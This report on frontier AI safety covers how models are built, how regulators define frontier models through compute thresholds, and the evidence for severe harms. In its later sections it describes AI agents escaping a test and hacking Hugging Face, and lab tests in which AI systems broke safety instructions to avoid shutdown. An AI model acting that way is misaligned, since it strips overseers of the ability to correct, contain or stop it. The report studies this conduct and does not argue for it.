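# Frontier AI safety as an international concern: what it covers, which practices are proposed, and how international bodies could evaluate them

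## Background: the models, their makers and the international bodies involved

Frontier AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to summarising a medical file, whereas older AI systems were each built for one job. "Frontier" models are those at or near the highest capability reached so far. "Severe harm" means harm on the scale of mass casualties, major damage to infrastructure or a lasting loss of human control. People who work on frontier AI safety test models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards around them, protect them from theft and debate how outsiders could check this work.

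Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the strongest models, but a serious failure could affect people anywhere. Since 2023, governments have met regularly to discuss this risk and have set up several bodies to study, test or regulate the models.

### How developers make a model

A general-purpose model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Developers run examples through the network, and after each error an algorithm, rather than a person, slightly adjusts the weights so that the next answer is a little closer to the correct one.

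The standard account of the stages comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review backed by more than 30 countries and organisations. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) begins with pre-training, in which developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model is trained mostly to predict the next fragment of text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which encodes a lot of information about the world but is not yet very good at following requests.

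Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Developers may train it further on chosen examples of good work. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, an automatic system scores the result, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Sometimes the score reflects the preferences of human raters. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer directly. Much of the worry about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals arises because the score may reward something other than what the developers wanted. Developers cannot rule this out by reading the model's weights, since, as Bengio and colleagues note, the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, so they have to test the model.

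Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model: the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the duration. Take 50,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 90 days, or about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds (round figures, for illustration only):

50,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

The amount of computation used in training appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is only a rough guide to capability, and it is becoming less accurate. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains had come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use. A "reasoning" model, for example, writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Longer reasoning often gives better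 answers on hard problems, but the training total doesn't include the computation it uses.

### Agents, and what release means

An AI agent is a model plus software, known as scaffolding, that lets it act. The user states a goal. The model proposes a step, such as opening a web page or running code, and the scaffolding carries it out and feeds the result back as new input. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. Scaffolding can also give the model a memory and let it direct other agents. The same model may therefore pose little danger in a chat window but considerably more with a command line and a network connection, which is one reason why testing a model differs from testing a finished system.

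Developers can release a model in two main ways. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own computers and customers send requests over the internet. The company can watch for misuse, block an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them privately and alter them. Bengio and colleagues say open weights benefit research and users who could never afford to train a model. They also point out that a developer cannot recall the weights after release, that users can remove the protections more easily, and that no company is monitoring for misuse.

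Developers can reproduce some of a model's capabilities without access to its weights. In distillation, they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation helps followers catch up cheaply, but it cannot advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to copy.

### Who builds the strongest models

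Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead frontier AI at the end of 2026. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest between them, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also training their own models. China has far more model makers, and their origins are less expected. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained without Nvidia hardware. The leading American companies have mostly kept their models' weights closed, while China is a major source of open-weight models.

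Estimates of the gap depend on what is being compared. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many test results into a single index, found that US developers had made every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, wrote that the American lead was six to nine months and that the United States had roughly seven times China's computing capacity. For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months behind closed models since January 2026. If that holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could be available for download within the same year, and the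 release could not be reversed.

Overall rankings also change quickly and hide differences between skills. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one general measure in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press story *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026). In July, British and American government testers had already found it well below the leading models at hacking tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). US officials attribute some of China's progress to distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and treats the uneven test results as some support for the accusation.

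CAISI's comparison covers models that the public can use. Companies usually use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and some are never released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that their makers appear to have used internally before release. Companies have a strong incentive to do this because they can use their best model to help build the next one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Claude's "very active role in designing the next Claude", and cites OpenAI's goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

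Outsiders know mainly what the companies choose to tell them about these models. Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing it, including a sharp increase in hacking ability. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses this case to argue that such reporting need not be burdensome. Other information comes from leaks. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported alarm among staff at both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. A Chinese summary of her reporting, 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告：内部AI模型能力过于强大，无法安全发布* (2026), adds that each company holds unreleased models far stronger than its public ones, and that researchers are debating whether to release future frontier models at all. The sources are anonymous, but some of the evidence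 is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to work out a line of proof for the Riemann hypothesis, which leading mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Inspections limited to released products would miss these models.

### How the subject reached diplomacy

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The attending governments declared that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, and they commissioned the scientific review that became the Safety Report. A second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024. That November, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco, according to a 2024 fact sheet from NIST, the US standards agency.

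The agenda then widened, and the names changed with it. Paris held an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, and New Delhi held an "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026. The institutes' network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this change as a renewed focus on the science of testing. For many governments, the wider agenda is more pressing. In his foreword to the 2026 Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied AI safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data.

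The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls it the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states, though CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations. Frontier safety shared the two days with recurring themes that included unequal access to AI, weak infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children. The Dialogue meets again in New York in 2027, when its co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for international AI governance.

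### The bodies and their powers

Five bodies matter most for the rest of the subject, and they differ in both membership and powers. The UN General Assembly created the UN's scientific panel in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows no more than two members from any one country, so the United States and China together can fill at most four seats. The panel issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first full report for 2027, according to the UN (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the panel and chairs the Safety Report, whose advisers include nominees from China and India.

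Neither of those two countries belongs to the measurement network (the Network). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 they finished their first guidance for outside evaluators. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes that guidance. The Network can spread good methods among governments that already cooperate, but China, which has many of the strongest open-weight models, is not a member.

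The G7 group of rich democracies wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers in 2023, under Japan's presidency. At the G7's request, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a scheme in which companies report on how they follow the code. The first round brought in 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and a streamlined version followed in May 2026 to attract smaller firms. Under the scheme, OECD staff check only that a company is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

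Only the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can compel a developer to act. Its enforcement powers over the makers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission, 2026), the office prefers to start with technical talks and uses stronger measures only when those are not enough. Its powers come from EU law, but most of the companies it supervises are based outside the EU.

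| Body | What it may do | What it may not do | Source for its terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Assess existing research in a yearly report | Prescribe policy or cover military AI | UN General Assembly |
| Safety Report | Review the evidence on frontier risks | Recommend specific policies | Bengio and colleagues |
| The Network | Share methods and run joint tests | Compel developers; it is a forum | NIST |
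| OECD and G7 | Publish company reports and delist firms | Verify the substance or certify a firm | OECD |
| EU AI Office | Demand model access, fine up to 3% of turnover, seek a recall | Act beyond the EU's AI Act | European Commission |

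## What counts as a frontier model

Each of these bodies needs a rule for deciding which models its work covers, and three kinds of rule are in use. A relative definition compares a model with the best current models, a compute definition counts the operations used to train it, and a capability definition depends on what it can do in tests. A model often meets one definition but not another, and legal duties usually don't apply to a model that falls outside the legal definition.

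### The definitions and what each is for

Leading developers adopted a relative definition of frontier AI at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, defines it as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition suits a voluntary pledge because the wording never needs updating and the companies that sign already know they are near the frontier.

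A regulator would find it harder to use a definition that compares models' capabilities, because nobody can say precisely when one model matches another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Test scores are related to capability but can give a badly distorted picture of it. Even a broad index has wide margins of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154, with a plausible range of 151.5 to 158.4.

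A model can also drop out of the frontier without changing. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score on that index, 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Gemini 3 Pro could still do everything it could do in 2025, but it no longer matched the best model.

According to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, the most common legal approach is to count the operations used to train a model. Officials can read this figure without expertise in biology or hacking, and because it is available before training, they can use it to select models for a closer look.

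Developers use capability definitions to help decide how much protection a model needs. They name a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, and then test for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices carry out a simulated sequence of steps towards an attack, with and without the model. The difference in their success rates measures what the model contributed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, which typically set thresholds for such abilities. Of the three definitions, this one is closest to the danger, but nobody can apply it until the model exists.

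### Compute thresholds in law

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models "with systemic risk" and does not use the word "frontier". The Act defines models with systemic risk as those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, although the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on criteria that include test results, autonomy, the tools the model can use and the number of users.

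California's law, SB 53, has a more rigid definition. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists its three conditions. The model must be designed for general output, adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks, and trained on a broad data set using more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model at 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the definition, however capable it is. Separately, the law places its heaviest duties on developers with revenues above $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review.

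New York's RAISE Act initially defined frontier models more broadly than California's law, but the final version covers the same models. The first version required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). It also covered smaller models distilled from frontier ones if the computing cost more than $5 million (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). The governor signed the amendment narrowing the definition in March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

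Some proposals set thresholds by spending rather than compute. A Michigan bill would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that five or ten more state definitions would make compliance much harder, and recommends a common standard. Congress has not set one. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, was still a bill in early December 2026, as was a draft circulated by Anthropic. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the Anthropic draft much weaker.

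California's legislature expected its definition to need revision. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update it, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. A count of training operations meets these criteria better than a capability test, which does badly on the first two and requires access to the model for the third.

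### Why a compute line ages

A compute line works only while a given number of operations produces roughly a given level of ability, and better algorithms keep changing that relationship. Researchers express the gain as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. If that factor is g per year, then after t years:

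compute needed = original compute / g^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated g at about six. At this rate, what takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and about 10^25 in 15 months. The first review of the definition is due about 15 months after Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. By then, a developer could use about a tenth of the compute to match a model that was exactly at California's threshold when he signed the law.

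*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three lower estimates, from Epoch AI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Gundlach and colleagues. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher one, based on how quickly later models reach a level that others have already achieved. One critic objected that this method starts from models such as Grok 3, whose makers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for poor algorithms. The critic expected the estimate to fall towards the usual range if those models were excluded.

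| Estimate of the yearly gain | Operations needed after one year for what took 10^26 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.8 times (Epoch AI: halving every 8 months) | 3.5 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| 3 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 4 times (Amodei) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 20 months |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| 60 times (the catch-up estimate) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7 months |

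Even at the slowest of these rates, a threshold becomes ten times too high in a little over two years. The formula is a simplification because it applies the same gain to every size of model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his made-up example, one technique gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 operations and a fourfold gain at 10^25. A university laboratory therefore cannot count on the gains a large company gets.

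In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used "considerably less", and the totals include reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*. But Kaplan said only "most", and Vladimir Nesov observed in a reply to that post that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

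Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on the same day that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could on its own miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. But at a sixfold yearly gain, a tenfold cut offsets only 15 months of progress, after which the threshold must be cut again. As chips get cheaper, more developers will also cross a low threshold with models that nobody would call frontier.

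Replacing operations with another training measure would not solve this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a base model predicts text. Kaplan replied that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. According to his figures, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous route.

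### Four hard cases

Problems with these definitions are easiest to see in models that are dangerous in an unusual way, or that few outsiders know about.

| Case | Relative definition | Training compute | Demonstrated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model some months behind | Fails | Can fail at 10^26 | Works if testing comes before release |
| Small specialised biology model | Fails | Fails | Works if someone tests it |
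| Model used only inside its company | Unclear which models to compare | Works above the line | Works if testers have access |
| Modest model with powerful tools | Uncertain | Fails | Works for the tools tested |

An open-weight model seven months behind the leaders, the average lag Epoch AI found for Chinese models, does not match the best models, so the Seoul wording excludes it. If the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold each year, reproducing a 10^26-operation result seven months later takes about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. Distillation could reduce that figure further. California's legislature acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

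A capability test suits this model better, since what the model can help someone do does not depend on its rank. Because release is irreversible, the model has to be tested beforehand, and the test cannot show how later users will modify it. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, tried to address this by covering some fine-tuned versions that cost more than $10 million to make, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

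The Seoul wording and SB 53 both exclude small biology models because they require generality, and a program that designs proteins may be unable to write a sentence. Yet Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high misuse potential. Lowering the general compute threshold would still leave these tools out. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

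Only the capability definition works for AI tools made for trained biologists, and its test has to change because a trial with novices reveals little about such tools. It would probably be better to give them their own rule than to call them frontier models, since the term would lose its meaning and most of the tools did not receive the high-misuse rating.

The relative definition becomes ambiguous when it is applied to internal models. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes the November model as a marked advance on Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Fable 5.2 may no longer count as frontier if "the most advanced models" includes the November model, but excluding it means ignoring the models that matter most inside the companies. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*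 (2026) reports that one unreleased system, "Model 2", scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

Compute is a better basis for defining internal models. SB 53 applies to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model above its 10^26 compute threshold, even if the company keeps the model in-house. The weakness of this definition is the threshold. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply, and McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on the threshold. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November, *Governor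 Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations for independent testing during training and development as well as deployment. Such testing would make a definition based on capability usable for internal models.

Finally, suppose a software firm takes a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, gives it a command line and a memory, and has it direct twenty copies of itself. The training total stays the same, so the model still falls below both compute thresholds. The Seoul definition covers "models or systems" and could include the finished agent, but the firm that built it may never have signed the commitments. The EU's designation criteria mention tools, but the Commission designates the underlying model, not every product built with it. The results of a capability test apply only to the set-up the testers tried,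 and a customer can connect a new tool afterwards.

### What a combined test would cost

Third Way argues that choosing the technically correct definition matters less than writing a policy that captures the worrying capabilities without holding back development. In practice, that means using the definitions in sequence. A regulator could set a low compute line, perhaps 10^25 operations, and revise it every year. Each model above the line would undergo a short set of automated capability tests, as would any model below it that gave the regulator a specific reason for concern. Models that scored close to the leading models, or showed a dangerous ability, would then undergo full testing with their tools attached.

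The EU's law comes closest to this because it lets the Commission consider models below its compute threshold. The California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed initiative, would combine the criteria differently. It lists measures of scale, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending and training runs above 10^26 operations, and adds a separate capability requirement. This would exempt a large company with unremarkable models, but could also exempt a small developer with a dangerous one.

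A rough budget shows where the money would go. All the prices here are assumptions, for illustration only:

- **Counting operations:** almost nothing, because developers already track their computing for their own budgets.
- **Short automated test:** 2,000 tasks at $10 each, or $20,000.
- **Full test:** ten specialists for two months at $25,000 a month each, or $500,000. A trial with human volunteers would add to this.

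If 30 models a year crossed the threshold and ten of them needed the full test, testing would cost $5.6 million a year in total. Testing a model would cost little compared with training it. With the chips from the earlier example, at $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and both stages of testing would add less than 4% to that. Staff would be harder to find than money, since ten full tests would take 200 months of specialist work, or about 17 people working full-time for a year. Developers would also object to the two-month wait.

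By contrast, training a biology tool with 10^22 operations costs about $14,000 on the same assumptions, and a full test would cost roughly 36 times as much. Few academic laboratories could pay for that, so a public body would have to cover the cost and decide which tools to test first.

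## Which harms separate frontier safety from other questions of AI governance

A regulator that tests models for dangerous abilities first has to decide which dangers count. Frontier safety covers only a small share of people's concerns about AI. It excludes biased hiring software, copied novels and lost jobs, although some of the usual reasons for treating frontier safety as a separate subject also apply to them.

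### Three kinds of harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by cause. In malicious use, a person sets out to do harm and the system helps, for example by explaining how to grow a pathogen or by writing code for a cyberattack. In a malfunction, the system fails and nobody intended the harm. Malfunctions include everyday errors, such as an invented legal precedent, but also misalignment, in which a system pursues a goal that conflicts with what the people responsible for it intend. Misalignment can lead to loss of control. Systemic harm results from widespread use of systems that may each work perfectly well, as when many employers stop hiring junior staff. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.)

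Each category contains both small and vast harms, so the classification alone does not distinguish frontier safety from other questions. Bengio and colleagues examine eight risks. Three could fairly directly cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. The other five are criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, unreliability, labour-market effects and the erosion of people's autonomy.

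The Safety Report's scope also reflects a division of labour. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition dropped these topics to concentrate on frontier risks, where the evidence is thinnest, and to complement broader assessments such as the UN panel's. Their omission is therefore weak evidence of how much they matter.

### Goals, capabilities and environment

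A second way to think about danger comes from work on AI agents by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio lists three conditions that could lead to loss of control: the system has a misaligned goal, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its environment lets it do so. He said all three came together in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

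The harm requires all three conditions. An incompetent system with a bad goal achieves little, and a competent one on a sealed computer cannot reach anything worth attacking. Removing any one condition would in principle prevent the harm, but developers cannot reliably check a model's goals, and their customers pay for capability. The environment is the easiest of the three to control, through network isolation, limited permissions and monitoring, although developers of open-weight models give up that control.

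The same scheme fits malicious use, except that the harmful goal belongs to a person. Safeguards such as refusals and account checks are meant to keep that person from using the capability. The scheme fits systemic harm poorly, since wages, for example, can fall without any person or machine having a harmful goal. This helps explain why frontier safety work concentrates on misuse and malfunction.

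### Five features that are supposed to set it apart

People who treat frontier safety as a separate subject point to five features: the harms are severe, they are linked to general capability, models can be dangerous before release, developers hold the evidence, and there are few past events to study. None of these features is unique to frontier safety.

The harms that concern frontier safety differ from other AI harms mainly in how they arrive. When harm builds up case by case, courts and engineers can respond after the early cases, though often too slowly. A single catastrophic event, such as an engineered pandemic, could kill very many people before anyone had time to correct the mistake. Severity is the most obvious difference, but ordinary AI harms can also be irreversible, and their totals can be enormous. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI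 (2026) cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes.

Hacking ability is strongly linked to general capability. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent must reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year, according to the UN panel. Some other harms do not increase with capability. Invented facts, for instance, have generally become less common as models have improved. Labour effects, however, probably depend on general capability as much as hacking does, since employers can only hand over work that a model can do.

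Persuasion is only partly a frontier safety question. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which each tenfold increase in training compute made models about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive. But the UN panel reports that post-training can raise persuasiveness by up to 51%, and that developers can tune even small open models to be as persuasive as frontier ones. A rule aimed at the largest models would therefore do little about AI propaganda.

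Before release, a model can be dangerous, as the OpenAI incident showed, and a thief could steal its weights. But copyright and privacy problems begin earlier, when developers collect books and personal data for training. Researchers have also found child sexual abuse material in some training sets. A regulator needs to inspect the data to address those problems, but for frontier safety it needs to watch a running system inside the company, which is considerably more intrusive.

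Developers hold most of the evidence on frontier risks. The UN panel notes that the companies under evaluation largely design the evaluation methods, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is standard. But developers also hold evidence on other harms, such as the conversation logs that would show how chatbots treat distressed users, and the panel wants national statistical offices to get more data from them on AI's economic effects. One difference is that people harmed by a chatbot, or their families, can go to court or to a journalist, whereas an unreleased model's ability to help with weapons may go unnoticed outside the company. Governments also hold some of the evidence, particularly on other states' use of AI, and much of it is classified.

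The shortage of past events causes the most trouble for anyone who wants a number. Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability p every year. The chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest value of p that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

ChatGPT launched about four years ago. With n = 4, the formula gives p ≈ 0.53, so four years without an AI-enabled pandemic cannot, on their own, rule out a yearly risk of about 50%. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but that judgment is based on biology and tests of models. It would take nearly 300 years without such a pandemic to lower the limit to 1%. The formula also assumes that p stays constant, although developers release stronger models every few months.

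Harmful responses from chatbots used in mental health, by contrast, can be measured. The UN panel reports that studies found them in 9% of interactions. A random sample of 1,000 conversations is enough to estimate such a rate to within about two percentage points, and researchers can then change the model and measure again.

| Area | Worst single event | Rises with general capability? | Arises before release? | Who holds the evidence? | Past cases |
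|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe frontier harm | Mass casualties or lasting loss of control | Strongly | Yes: escape, theft or internal misuse | Mainly developers, some governments | Very few |
| Bias | Unfair decisions by one widely used system | Not reliably | Its causes do, in training data | Developers, employers, people affected | Many |
| Privacy | Exposure of millions of people's data | Partly | Yes, during data collection | Companies and regulators | Many |
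| Copyright | Copying of whole libraries | Weakly | Yes, during training | Developers, and courts once owners sue | Many |
| Labour effects | Usually gradual, with no single event | Strongly | Rarely | Employers, statistical offices, developers | Many, but causes are hard to separate |
| Consumer safety | A fault that reaches every user at once | Mixed | Rarely | Companies, users and families | Many |

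These contrasts are matters of degree. Frontier safety differs most from other AI governance questions in how severe the harms could be and how few past cases there are. It differs only slightly in the other three respects, because labour effects also rise with capability, copyright problems also begin before release, and companies also hold much of the evidence on consumer harm. The argument for treating frontier safety separately therefore depends on all five differences together. When a harm might happen only once and has few precedents, people must act on indirect evidence, and companies with a stake in the conclusions hold most of that evidence.

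### How strong the evidence is for each severe harm

**Cyberattacks** have the strongest evidence, because both AI's ability to help with them and its use in real attacks are documented. The UN panel reports that models of the Mythos generation found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers within a few weeks. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending two malformed packets. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Bengio and colleagues report a real attack from November 2025 in which the attackers automated 80–90% of the work.

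Their evidence ended in December 2025, when nobody had yet reported an AI system carrying out a complete attack by itself. That finding is now out of date. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that no human directed the individual steps of the summer 2026 intrusion. It is still unclear whether AI has made cyberattacks more frequent or more damaging overall. Better detection may explain part of any increase in recorded attacks, and Mozilla's figures show that defenders benefit from the same ability. The evidence therefore strongly supports the possibility of severe cyber harm but does not establish how likely it is.

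There is good evidence for the early steps of **loss of control** but very little for the severe outcome. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and in the OpenAI incident, agents evaded restrictions outside a staged experiment. Whether that incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and in February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. The UN panel applies it to any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A failure that people eventually stop could meet the panel's definition while it lasts, but not Bengio and colleagues' definition.

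The UN panel does not predict severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing, but it does not treat that uncertainty as reassuring. This position seems right on the present evidence. Experts still disagree about whether outcomes such as human extinction are plausible.

**Biological weapons** are harder to study because a realistic experiment could be dangerous or illegal, so researchers use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. One developer's controlled study found that models without safeguards helped substantially more with substitute tasks than internet access alone. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small and used weaker models.

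Specialised biological tools add to the concern. Researchers have used one to design a heavily modified virus, although it infects bacteria, not people. A survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Would-be attackers still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, and experts disagree about how much protection these barriers provide. In July 2026, the UN panel concluded that AI was lowering the expertise needed, but that scientists still poorly understood the extent of the risk. There is decent evidence that models can help with parts of the work, but no good estimate of how much they change the chance of an attack.

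**Chemical weapons** have received less attention from evaluators. In one early demonstration, researchers made trivial changes to a tool for designing less toxic molecules and used it to design more toxic ones. Producing and using a weapon takes much more than designing a toxic molecule, and treaty obligations limit how much researchers can study the later steps.

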